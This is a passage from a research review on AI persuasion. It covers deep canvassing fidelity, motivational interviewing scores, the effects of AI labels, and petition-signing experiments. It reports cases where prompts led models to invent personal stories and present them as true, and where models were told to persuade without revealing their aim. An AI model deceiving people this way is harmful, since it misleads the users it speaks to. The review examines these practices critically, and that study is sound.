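Several of these trials also measured a different outcome, prejudice or warmth towards a group, which a story about one of its members is well suited to change. The eight-prompt comparison measured agreement with policies on hundreds of topics. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because policy views changed about as much as prejudice in the immigration trial, and in the refugee experiments people's support for helping refugees changed while their general impressions of them did not. The topic may matter more than whether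 a trial measures feelings or policy views, because a team that rebuilds one intervention picks a topic that suits it.

The instructions were also often more elaborate. Crabtree and colleagues specified the stages of the conversation, and Bashardoust and colleagues revised their prompts after pilot runs and advice from people who had worked with refugees. Each prompt in the eight-prompt comparison was a paragraph long. Better instructions may make a technique work better, but none of these trials randomly assigned people to a short or a long version of the same prompt. Jeboda and colleagues also wrote detailed instructions, and their model followed them, but people did not become noticeably more helpful.

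### Which sense of transfer each trial tests

The table sorts the trials by whether the intervention worked better than no persuasion (effect), as well as it does when people deliver it (parity), or better than other strategies (lead).

| Trial | Effect | Parity | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, deep canvassing | Yes, with lower prejudice after five weeks | Not tested | Not tested |
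| Crabtree and colleagues, moral reframing | Probably, at first | Not tested | Not tested |
| Offer-Westort and colleagues, scripted canvassing | Uncertain because of dropout | Only against an earlier study | Not tested |
| Bashardoust and colleagues, roleplay | Yes, at first | Not tested | Over debunking in the UK, less clearly in Kenya |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, contact | Yes, but mostly gone in a week | Not tested | Not tested |
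| Jeboda and colleagues, shared identity | On how people saw immigrants, not clearly on helping | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hewitt and colleagues, deliberation | Yes, on policy opinions | Similar direction, but no depolarisation, against earlier polls | Not tested |

The parity column is nearly empty because no trial had people and a model deliver the same intervention to participants from the same pool. Comparing the model's d of −0.12 on prejudice with the 0.07 that human canvassers achieved on immigration is no substitute for such a trial, because doorstep and online studies measure effects so differently.

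A team could fill the lead column more cheaply because it needs no human canvassers. They could test the deep canvassing conversation on immigration against a basic prompt and an information prompt, then measure prejudice again after five weeks.

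## Whether models carry out the technique they are given

When a model with a deep canvassing prompt persuades poorly, the technique is to blame only if the model used it. Researchers who evaluate school and health programmes have the same problem with teachers and nurses. They usually divide implementation fidelity into five parts, and each applies to a conversation with a model:

- Adherence: whether the steps of the technique took place. A deep canvassing conversation without a story is missing one.
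- Dose: how much of the technique the person received, for example how many turns they stayed for.
- Quality of delivery: how well the model carried out each step. A good reflection captures what the person meant, while a poor one repeats their words.
- Responsiveness: whether the person took part and took in the message. Someone who types "ok" five times gives a listener nothing to work with.
- Difference from the comparison: whether the other group got something else. A model with a basic prompt may also ask questions and tell stories.

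People rarely carry out a technique perfectly either. Kalla and Broockman's trained canvassers got voters to tell a story in 69 per cent of the conversations meant to include one, so it is fair to hold a model to the standard that trained people meet.

### The prompt and the doorstep protocol

Hackenburg and colleagues published their full prompts. The table compares their deep canvassing prompt with the conversation that People's Action used at the door. It leaves out the first step, in which the canvasser finds the right voter.

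| What the canvasser does | What the researchers told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Asks for the voter's opinion and reasons, showing neither pleasure nor displeasure | Ask open questions, repeat back what the person says, and validate their emotions |
| Exchanges stories about immigrants | Nothing specific, though anecdotes are one option once the person's view is clear |
| Exchanges stories about needing help | Nothing |
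| Makes the case | Offer evidence, facts, context or anecdotes after listening |
| Brings up contradictions | Gently challenge inconsistencies |
| Answers the voter's objections | Nothing specific |
| Asks whether and why the voter's opinion has changed | Help the person reach new conclusions by reflecting |

The prompt matches deep canvassing well on listening but badly on stories. In the experiments with human canvassers, the persuasive effect came from the stories, and good listening added nothing measurable. The prompt made stories optional, though they are the best-supported part of the technique, and built the conversation around listening, which may not matter. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence about listening followed by argument, but much weaker evidence about the non-judgmental exchange of narratives that Kalla and Broockman tested.

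The separate storytelling prompt included an exchange of stories but not the patient listening. Models did 1.5 percentage points better with it than with deep canvassing, and part of the difference may come from the number of factual claims they made. In the third study, storytelling did 2.7 points better than deep canvassing and produced 4.5 more claims per conversation. At the study's estimated rate of 0.30 points per claim, those extra claims would be worth about 1.4 points.

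The deep canvassing prompt also partly contradicted the general instructions that came before every strategy prompt. The researchers first told the model to say hello and "then start persuading", but in the canvassing paragraph they told it to begin with questions and hold back its evidence until it understood the person.

### What the conversations contained

Message counts from the third study give some idea of which instruction the models followed. The figures below are averages per conversation, and the last column is the number of fact-checkable claims divided by the number of messages the model sent.

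| Prompt | Participant's messages | Model's messages | Claims | Claims per model message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep canvassing | 6.7 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Basic | 5.8 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Storytelling | 5.6 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Information | 5.4 | 6.4 | 21.8 | 3.4 |

Too little exposure probably does not explain deep canvassing's poor result. Participants wrote more messages with that prompt than with any other, so on average they had more time to hear the argument, although some conversations were still short.

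The prompt told the models to listen and then provide evidence, and they seem to have done the first much better than the second. They made only about one checkable claim in every three messages. In the second conversation of the first study, GPT-4o averaged 0.9 claims across about nine messages, so many of those conversations probably contained no checkable facts. They may still have contained moral arguments or anecdotes, which the count would not include.

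The experiment's design may also have weakened the listening. Every participant had already rated the policy and typed out their reasons before the conversation, so a model that opened by asking for their view was partly repeating the questionnaire. In about half of the conversations, the researchers had also given the model those reasons. Because participants in the other groups had explained their views too, any benefit from putting an opinion into words was shared by all groups, which reduced the difference between deep canvassing and the comparison.

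In about half of the third study's conversations, a scoring model also chose each reply from 20 drafts generated with the same strategy prompt. It picked the draft it predicted would be most persuasive, whether or not that draft followed the technique most closely.

### How much poor fidelity can explain

If a model follows a technique in only some conversations, the measured effect is a blend. Let *a* be the share of conversations that follow the technique, and suppose that in the rest the model argues as it would by default. Then

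observed effect = *a* × effect when delivered + (1 − *a*) × effect of the default

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technique moves opinion by 12 points when the model carries it out, and that ordinary arguing moves it by 8. If half of the conversations follow the technique and the rest use ordinary arguing, the observed effect is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 10 points. If a quarter follow it, the effect is 9, and if none do, it is 8. Conversations that don't follow the technique can therefore hide all of its advantage over ordinary arguing, but they can't bring the observed effect below 8 points.

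Subtracting the default from both sides makes the reason clearer:

observed effect − default = *a* × (effect when delivered − default)

Since *a* cannot be negative, a technique that scores below the default must have done worse than the default in the conversations that followed it. Dilution makes this shortfall look smaller than it is. Deep canvassing, for example, scored 1.53 points below the basic prompt. If only half of the conversations had followed the technique, those conversations would have scored 1.53 ÷ 0.5 = 3.06 points below it.

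This means that "the model didn't really do it" is not enough to defend deep canvassing. A successful defence needs a third kind of conversation, in which the model attempts the technique and delivers a version that is worse than ordinary arguing. For example, it might ask sympathetic questions for several turns and never get to a story or an argument. Suppose this happens in 60 per cent of conversations and moves opinion by only 4 points, while 20 per cent follow the technique properly and 20 per cent fall back on ordinary arguing:

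0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4 points

The result is now below the 8 points for ordinary arguing, although the full technique is still the best of the three.

The message counts fit this explanation, since questions took up turns that arguments could have filled. So does the weak result of Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview, which contained no arguments. But the lost facts explain only about 0.6 of the 3.5 points by which deep canvassing trailed in the third study. The missing stories and uncheckable arguments would have to account for much of the rest, and a count of factual claims can't show whether they do.

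### Keeping to an assigned message

Models can keep to a simple assigned message for at least a few turns. In an experiment by Jeboda and colleagues on immigrants' identity, two people read every conversation without knowing the model's instructions and classified it as a shared-, dual- or separate-identity message or the control topic. Their classifications matched the instructions 93.7 to 99.5 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. The two readers agreed on 96.8 per cent of the conversations before discussing the rest.

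The participants were much worse at recognising what they had heard. In the shared-identity group, 65 per cent gave the wrong answer when asked what the model had mostly talked about, and nearly half of those who were wrong thought it had argued for dual identities. The readers could compare many conversations, while each participant saw only one. Asking participants which technique a model used is therefore a poor way to check whether it followed its instructions, though it shows what they understood from the conversation.

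The team also used software to measure how close in meaning the model's messages were to each assigned message. The shared-identity message scored about as high in the dual- and separate-identity conversations as in its own, which may explain some of the participants' confusion. But such software mostly detects what a text is about, so a model arguing against a shared American identity could score as high as one arguing for it.

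These conditions made it easy for the model to follow its instructions. The conversations lasted five rounds, and the prompts laid out the model's role, aim and techniques, and the structure of each round. A reader can also recognise a message about shared identity without judging whether the model argued it well. Deep canvassing is more demanding because the model has to change its approach partway through, depending on what the person has said.

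### Scores for motivational interviewing

Argyle and colleagues' model imitated motivational interviewing, a method in which counsellors mainly ask open questions and reflect back what the client says, and avoid confronting or persuading. Trained coders grade these sessions with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) scheme. They give overall scores from 1 to 5 for technique and for the relationship with the client, and count particular behaviours, including reflections. A simple reflection repeats what the client said, while a complex one adds a meaning or feeling the client had only implied.

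*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) used MITI to score ten models. The material was 96 handcrafted transcripts and 34 recorded sessions between an addiction psychiatrist and patients in Bengaluru. A model wrote a replacement for each of the therapist's lines. On the handcrafted transcripts, eight of the ten models were at least "fair" on all four main measures. Only the three best models were tested on the recorded sessions, where they outscored the psychiatrist.

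| Measure, recorded sessions | Threshold for "good" | Psychiatrist | Three best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 50% | 39% | 96–99% |
| Reflections per question | 2 | 1.2 | 2.8–8.7 |
| Median words per reply | None | 7 | 27–46 |

In an overall ranking that penalised long replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

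These scores probably exaggerate how well the models would do as counsellors. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" can be the most helpful reply but gets no credit under MITI, while a complex reflection always counts. In one session, a patient described his father drinking spirits straight in the morning. The psychiatrist asked, "No dilution?", and the patient went on talking. All three models instead wrote at least a sentence interpreting the patient's feelings. A counsellor who did that at every turn would score very well but might exhaust the patient.

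*MIThinker* (2026), which describes a system for training language models as counsellors, uses a more sensible standard. It compares the models with real counsellors in high-quality sessions, so a model that asks a larger share of open questions than those counsellors do misses the target. It also measures the counsellor's share of the talking, and a lower share is better.

The more serious limitation is that the patients in Jha and colleagues' study could not respond to the models. Their lines were fixed, and each model saw the original therapist's earlier lines in place of its own. This kept the transcript coherent, but a model could not lose track of the conversation, repeat itself or alienate the patient. None of the models did anything that MITI classes as contrary to the method, such as confronting the patient, but the original therapist was directing the conversation throughout.

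Models have done worse in live conversations. In a 2025 study by Oster and colleagues, cited by Jha and colleagues, GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors playing patients. It scored 2.5 for technique and 2.7 for the relationship, below the "fair" thresholds of 3 and 3.5. The live format may not be the only reason. The two studies used different models, and Jha and colleagues repeatedly revised their prompt to improve adherence, while Oster and colleagues used a simple one.

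The faults vary between studies too. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *CAMI*, found that all the model counsellors they tested relied too much on questions and reflected too little. Jha and colleagues' best models had the opposite tendency, though the ten models still did worst on reflections per question. Another team replaced therapists' lines in the same way, using three Chinese models, and found that only 24 to 31 per cent of reflections were complex. So how closely a model follows a technique depends a good deal on the model and its instructions.

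People are no more dependable than models at carrying out a technique. According to Jha and colleagues, most trials of motivational interviewing never measured whether the counsellors did it properly, and counsellors' skill varies even under long supervision. Research on language-model counsellors has the same gap. In a 2025 review that Jha and colleagues cite, only 6 of 15 studies checked in any way whether the technique was carried out properly.

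These results make it less likely that models cannot listen at all in deep canvassing, since the better ones can write good listening replies when given detailed instructions. It is uncertain whether the models in the 2025 comparison wrote such replies, because their instructions were one paragraph long and one of the models was GPT-4o.

### Stories a model does not have

Techniques that call for a personal story pose a fidelity problem specific to models. A canvasser can describe being ill without insurance, or a friend's fear of deportation, but a model has never been ill and has no friends, so it must use someone else's story or invent one.

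In the short description of their methods for the 2025 comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues say that the storytelling strategy focuses on "sharing personal experiences". The prompt itself told the model that its strength was communicating "authentic personal experiences", and then told it to make the story about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE not in person". This stopped the model from pretending to have a human life. But the researchers gave it no such person, so to follow the instruction it had to make one up and present the story as true.

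A fact-check would miss most of these invented stories, because nobody can look up an unnamed acquaintance from an online conversation. A persuasive model could therefore earn a high accuracy score while making such stories up.

A model could get closer to the human technique by retelling a real person's documented experience, much as Kalla and Broockman's canvassers did when they showed voters a video. The listener would still hear a true story about the group, but the model would not be sharing an experience of its own. Whether that matters to the listener has more to do with who is speaking than with how faithfully the technique is carried out.

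A model could also tell an invented story and say that it is invented. That would be honest and might work, since people are moved by fiction, but it would be a different technique from the one canvassers proved. An experiment could compare the options by giving three groups the same story, described as a real person's experience, described as an invented example, or given no description. For the descriptions to be honest, however, the first group would need a true story and the second a closely matched invented one.

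### Why good transcripts can mislead

Cooperative participants may make it easier for a model to follow the deep canvassing technique closely, and they may also be more likely to change their minds. So if researchers coded every conversation and found that people changed their minds more when the model followed the technique closely, that wouldn't by itself show that following it closely caused the change.

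An invented example shows how large this error can be. Imagine that 100 talkative participants each move 10 points and 100 curt ones each move 2, whatever the model does. Talkative people give the model more to reflect on, so 80 of their conversations follow the technique closely, compared with 20 of the curt people's. The average change in the faithful conversations is

(80 × 10 + 20 × 2) ÷ 100 = 8.4 points

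In the others, the average is (20 × 10 + 80 × 2) ÷ 100 = 3.6 points. The gap is 4.8 points, even though following the technique had no effect on anyone.

The same doubt applies to Costello and colleagues' finding that hearing a concrete story predicted the largest changes. It also applies to Jeboda and colleagues' finding that participants in the shared-identity group whose own messages came closer to the assigned message were more willing to act on behalf of immigrants (a partial correlation of 0.23). These participants may have absorbed the message or agreed with it from the start. Jeboda and colleagues treat the correlation as evidence about the process and make no causal claim.

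Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the patient's lines the same for every model, so each model faced an equally cooperative patient. Because the patient cannot change in response to the model, this method can measure how well a model delivers a technique but not the technique's effect.

Random assignment can measure both. Researchers could give some models a one-paragraph deep canvassing prompt and others a detailed protocol with a true story to tell, then have coders score the conversations without knowing which was which. Suppose the detailed version raised the share of faithful conversations from 40 to 80 per cent and the average change of opinion by 1 point. By the dilution formula, a faithful conversation would then be worth

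1 ÷ (0.80 − 0.40) = 2.5 points

more than an unfaithful one. This holds only if the detailed prompt changes minds through fidelity alone. If it also led the model to write longer replies or use more facts, some of the 2.5 points would belong to those, so the researchers would need to keep length and claim density about equal in the two groups.

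## What depends on the speaker and the relationship

A model could follow the deep canvassing protocol word for word and still change fewer minds than a canvasser, if the technique depends on who is speaking. Canvassers bring several things to a doorstep that are not in the script, and each is a possible relational precondition:

- Human presence: someone has given up an evening to stand at the door, and the voter may feel that this deserves a hearing. A model gives up nothing.
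- Mutual disclosure: canvasser and voter both reveal something personal, so both take a risk. A model has nothing private to reveal.
- Standing from lived experience: a canvasser who has gone without health insurance can speak about it with authority. A model knows about it only from text.
- A listener who could have judged: acceptance means more from someone who might have disapproved. If people think a machine can't disapprove, its acceptance may mean little to them.
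- Accountability: a canvasser has a face and answers to an organisation, so a lie can have consequences. A model has no reputation among the neighbours to lose.
- A continuing tie: people care what a friend will think of them next week. Most experimental chats end for good after a few minutes.

Deep canvassing can't require an ongoing relationship, because the canvassers in the field experiments were strangers to the voters. Those experiments less easily rule out a dependence on other features of the speaker or the relationship. One way to test for this is to keep the words the same and change what people believe about the speaker.

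### When people think the argument comes from a machine

For a single written message, the speaker seems to matter little. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't name an author to the rest. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale. The gain with the AI label was 1.0 point smaller than with the human label and 0.1 points larger than with no label, but neither difference was statistically significant.

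Given its margin of error, the study could have missed a reduction of up to 2.9 points from the AI label relative to the human one, almost a third of the average effect. Older participants did respond less well to the AI label, by about 3.1 points.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, also found no sign that a model is less persuasive in conversation when it is introduced as an AI. Their 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it with facts for two rounds. Some participants were told the model was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Participants' confidence in their beliefs fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two introductions. Telling the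 model to sound more human made no significant difference either.

The "expert" label was a weak test of human presence, because the researchers never said the expert was a person. In their comments afterwards, 45 per cent of the people given this label clearly took the partner for a human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor above 500,000, meaning that the data were over 500,000 times more likely under a simple statistical model without the label than under a fuller one. But the fuller model also included writing style and every interaction, so the figure is much weaker evidence about the label alone than its size suggests.

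A later experiment did find a large penalty for the AI label. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited British and American people with negative attitudes to the Covid vaccine. Claude Sonnet 4 argued for three rounds against a Covid conspiracy theory that each person believed. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI, and others that it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make the human labels believable. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and about 12.9 with the human label. The researchers had predicted the reverse because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine.

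Part of this gap may come from who stayed in the analysis. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which was about a third of those given the human label, and left roughly 180. Those who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If the 87 had changed by the same 7.1 points as the AI-label group, the average for everyone given the human label would have been

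(180 × 12.9 + 87 × 7.1) ÷ 267 ≈ 11.0 points

The gap would then be 3.9 points instead of 5.8. If the 87 had not changed, the gap would be 1.6. The label probably mattered, but less than the published comparison suggests.

Ballot and colleagues offer two reasons why they found a penalty when Boissin and colleagues did not. Health is a more personal subject than most conspiracy theories, and people may have grown warier of chatbots between the two studies. Their participants saw the AI-labelled partner as less neutral (d = −0.52), and in a statistical analysis this accounted for 3.9 points of the gap. However, participants rated their partner's neutrality after the conversation, so those who had changed their minds may have rated their partner as fairer because of it.

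Other evidence also suggests that trust in the speaker matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that participants led to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. If this effect comes from what people currently think of AI, it could grow or disappear as those opinions change, even if the technique and the model stay the same.

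Ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute for measured changes of opinion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which readers rated arguments as less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In another, an AI label made the source seem less competent, but people were just as willing to use its advice.

A model that seems more human is also not necessarily more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person. When the researchers limited the models to short, slow messages like a human's, participants rated them 7.5 points more human-like on a 0–100 scale, but the models became 4.2 points less persuasive.

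### Feeling heard by a machine

An AI label has a clearer effect on how a conversation feels. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation in their lives. Each person received a reply written by either another participant or Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot. The researchers randomly labelled the replies as human or AI, whatever their real source, and 456 people rated the replies they received.

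The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard, and the AI label made them feel less heard. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page that reanalyses the study's data, gives results that correspond to about d = 0.44 for the chatbot's replies and d = −0.52 for the AI label. The two effects did not depend on each other, so they can simply be added. Compared with a person's reply labelled as human, a chatbot's reply labelled as AI should score

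0.44 − 0.52 = −0.08

The difference is close to zero. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes the same result in words: people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the labels were accurate.

The label effect is well replicated. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them, and rated human-labelled replies lower if they suspected the writer had used AI. Believing that AI was involved lowered ratings mainly for replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, which readers may find hard to believe of a machine.

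Other research suggests that good writing can outweigh the label. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose before each reply whether it should come from a human or an AI, and labelled every reply truthfully. In the first three of their four studies, people chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies higher, by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies. How a model compares with people depends a good deal on who those people are. The AI's lead fell to about 0.2 points in the third study, where the human replies came from crisis responders or from people whom raters had picked as highly empathetic.

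*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it. This preference could matter more to a campaign than the ratings, because a chatbot that makes people feel heard has no effect on those who never open the chat.

For those who do open it, feeling less heard need not make them any less persuaded. In the experiment by Santoro and colleagues, good listening by human canvassers improved people's opinion of the canvasser without making them more persuaded. The loss of persuasion that comes through feeling heard is

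loss = drop in feeling heard × persuasion gained per unit of feeling heard

Suppose each standard deviation increase in feeling heard increased opinion change by 0.05 standard deviations, an invented figure small enough for most experiments to miss. The AI label would then reduce opinion change by 0.52 × 0.05 = 0.026 standard deviations, or about 0.65 points on a 0–100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25.

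The calculation covers only one route. An AI label might also reduce trust in the speaker's facts or motives, as Ballot and colleagues' results on neutrality suggest. Santoro and colleagues varied how well a person listened, and their experiment makes it unlikely that deep canvassing depends on feeling heard. But the listener was always a person, so the experiment can't show whether deep canvassing depends on having a human listener.

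Human persuaders do not seem to gain much from a relational approach in text either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or reflective listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this is only a correlation, but it shows no sign of a human advantage in listening or storytelling that a model would have to match.

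### Telling a machine personal things

A machine's inability to judge could be an advantage. Boissin and colleagues cite 2014 work by Lucas and colleagues, which found that virtual humans (computer-generated characters that talk with people) increase people's willingness to disclose. Boissin and colleagues also suggest that admitting a doubt to a machine in private is less embarrassing. Ballot and colleagues cite research on mental health and alcohol counselling which suggests that people use chatbots to discuss stigmatised subjects without fear for their reputation. If so, the possibility of judgement hinders deep canvassing, and removing it should help.

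Talking to a machine can also do people as much good as talking to a person. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which people disclosed their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited emotionally and psychologically, whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI.

More recent results give less support to the idea that people open up more to a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 German students exchange answers to questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers were written beforehand, either by other students or by Google's PaLM 2 model posing as fictional students. Some participants answered personal questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship, and others answered small-talk questions.

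Among people who answered personal questions, those told their partner was an AI used about the same share of self-disclosing words as those told it was a human, but they wrote less, averaging 182 words instead of 198. Contrary to their expectation, Ballot and colleagues found that people considered an AI-labelled partner slightly more threatening to their self-image (d = 0.24).

These findings may differ because the machines behaved differently. In Kleinert and colleagues' study, participants and partners answered the same preset questions without arguing, while Ballot and colleagues' model argued against a belief that people cared about. People may find it easy to swap personal answers with a machine but unpleasant to be corrected by one. A deep canvassing conversation includes both, so the advantage could disappear when the model starts to argue.

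Kleinert and colleagues' study is also the most direct test of mutual disclosure. When participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer after the personal questions to the fictional students, whose answers the model wrote, than to the real ones (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-step scale). The model's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. Labeling the partner as an AI reduced average closeness across both kinds of answers from 4.17 to 3.72. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI still felt about one step closer to it by the end than at the start.

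So a model can produce the feeling of mutual disclosure by describing experiences that nobody had, though it does this less well when people know that it is a model. The study used only six sets of human answers to the personal questions and six from the model, so a few unusually reserved students could have affected the comparison. The study did not measure opinions, so it is unclear whether closeness makes people easier to persuade. Kleinert and colleagues did measure trust with a game played for real money, but nearly half of the participants sent their partner the maximum amount, so the game could not distinguish between the groups.

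Even if people did tell a model more about their own experiences, the model might not persuade them any better. Kalla and Broockman found that canvassers persuaded voters just as well without asking for the voters' own stories.

### Lived experience and accountability

The speaker's standing is harder to dismiss. Canvassers had true stories of their own to tell, though they did not need to belong to the group they spoke about. Listeners who know that a model has no such stories may doubt the one it tells or care less about it.

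The label experiments on persuasion do not test this, because they used arguments and evidence. Gallegos and colleagues point out that logical, factual text may be credible whoever wrote it, and they expect a larger penalty when a model writes more personal, human-sounding appeals. Rubin and colleagues found the largest penalty for emotional sharing, which fits that prediction, although they measured empathy and support rather than persuasion.

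A better test would combine two kinds of message, a personal story and a factual argument, with two labels, human and AI. If standing matters, the AI label should reduce the story's effect more than the argument's. Suppose it reduced the argument's effect by 1 point and the story's by 4. The test would need to detect the 3-point difference between those reductions. That takes about four times as many people as detecting a 3-point effect of the label averaged over both messages, because the difference depends on four separate group averages. Gallegos and colleagues planned for about 1,500 people to detect a 3-point difference between two of their three labels, so a good test of standing would probably need several thousand.

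The evidence on accountability is indirect. If people distrust a model because nobody is accountable for what it writes, adding a responsible person should help. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* tested labels that attributed the same kind of advice to a human, an AI, or both together. Readers rated the AI's advice as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) than the human's. The joint label did no better than the AI label, so adding a person did not restore trust, though readers may have imagined someone passing on the AI's answer without checking it.

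Accountability also does little during a conversation if the listener can't tell when the speaker is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accountability could still make a canvasser more careful beforehand, or matter later, when a voter repeats a false claim to a neighbour who knows better. A survey taken straight after a chat would miss both effects.

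### Friends, familiar assistants and voices

An ongoing relationship may matter a great deal for influence techniques other than deep canvassing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research by Schein and colleagues on friend-to-friend texting and turnout in the 2018 American midterm elections as evidence that relationships can make messages unusually effective. The paper therefore cautions that a model that out-persuades strangers may not out-persuade people the listener already knows and trusts.

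A friend's text reminding someone to vote might work because the person is more likely to read it, the friend knows how to word it, and the friend may later ask whether they voted. A model could help the friend word the message, but a message sent under the model's own name would lack the other two advantages. Many people already intend to vote, so a friend's success at reminding them would not show that friends are equally good at changing opinions.

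Someone who talks to the same assistant every day may form a different kind of tie with it. Kleinert and colleagues found that closeness grew within 15 minutes even under an AI label, which suggests that such a tie could begin quickly. They call for longitudinal studies to find out whether these relationships last. Familiarity might make an assistant more persuasive, because it has information about the person's values and has been useful before, or less persuasive, because the person has seen it make mistakes.

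The label experiments described here can't settle this, because each tested a message or conversation with an unfamiliar partner. Researchers could give people an assistant to use for a month, then randomly assign each person to discuss a policy with either that assistant or a new one running on the same model. If the familiar assistant changed more minds, the difference would come from the shared history, including whatever the assistant had learned about the person. A third group could talk to a new assistant that had been given the old one's notes, which would separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the relationship.

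The label experiments all used text, which removes a canvasser's face, tone and physical presence. These may matter less than expected. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites research in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than written ones, and Santoro and colleagues' listening experiment took place over video. But a video call differs from a doorstep visit, and the experiment had a human listener and did not test a synthetic voice. A voter may let a canvasser finish a story out of politeness, but it is unknown whether people would do the same for a machine that spoke aloud.

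## Experiments on getting people to act

Most experiments with models have measured what people think rather than what they do. Psychologists have tested a separate set of techniques for getting people to act, and some, such as making a plan, aren't meant to change opinions at all. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two experiments in which models used such techniques to get people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The researchers reused the information strategy from the 2025 comparison of eight prompts, which several of them had also worked on.

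### Signing a real petition

The participants were 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom who took paid online surveys in September 2025 or March 2026. Each first rated a petition and the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. The causes included protecting trees, electoral reform and letting asylum seekers work. Most participants then chatted with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth instead chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes.

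Afterwards, everyone could sign the real petition. To sign, they had to go to a separate page, enter a name and email address, agree to receive the organisation's emails and submit the form. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. This is a stricter test than asking about intentions, which can rise without any change in behaviour, as they did with some of the vaccination messages that Saccardo and colleagues tested.

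The first experiment, with 8,000 people and five models, measured four actions. Participants could sign, donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and click a button up to 100 times to raise 3p a click for the organisation. They could then redirect the money they raised to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. The table compares the control group with people who had the persuasive conversation.

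| Action | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp |
| Leaving the money raised with the petition's organisation | +11.3 pp |
| Share of the bonus donated | +4.9 pp, or about 8p |
| Clicking to raise money | +2.3 clicks |

The clicking result is the weakest of the four, and it loses statistical significance without the petition on child poverty.

The second experiment collected 9,950 responses and used models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 points and the share of people who directed a 25p donation to the petition's organisation by 6.1 points. Better techniques probably account for less than half of the increase in signing between the experiments. Both experiments included a prompt telling the model to give information about the issue, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16, presumably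 because the models and some of the petitions had changed.

### The techniques and the human research behind them

The second experiment compared eight strategies. In each, the researchers added a passage on method to the same general instruction to get a signature.

- Emotional activation: use vivid images, ask the person to imagine the lives of those affected, and present their situation as an injustice. This draws on research into empathy and moral outrage.
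- Implementation intentions: help the person form an if-then plan that fixes when, where and how they will act. Such plans are for people who intend to do something but never get round to it. A 2025 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covers 642 tests of them.
- Identity labelling: encourage people to see themselves as someone who acts on their values. The idea comes from the "be a voter" experiment and a later one that asked young children to be "a helper".
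- Commitment escalation: lead the person from agreeing on values to stating an intention and then making a pledge. It descends from the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request prepares the way for a large one.
- Anticipated regret: have the person imagine how they would feel later if they had done nothing. Much of the research behind it concerns health.
- Issue information: give new facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause.
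- Impact information: show how one person's action leads to measurable results. This draws on studies of charitable giving and collective action.
- Combined: choose freely among all seven.

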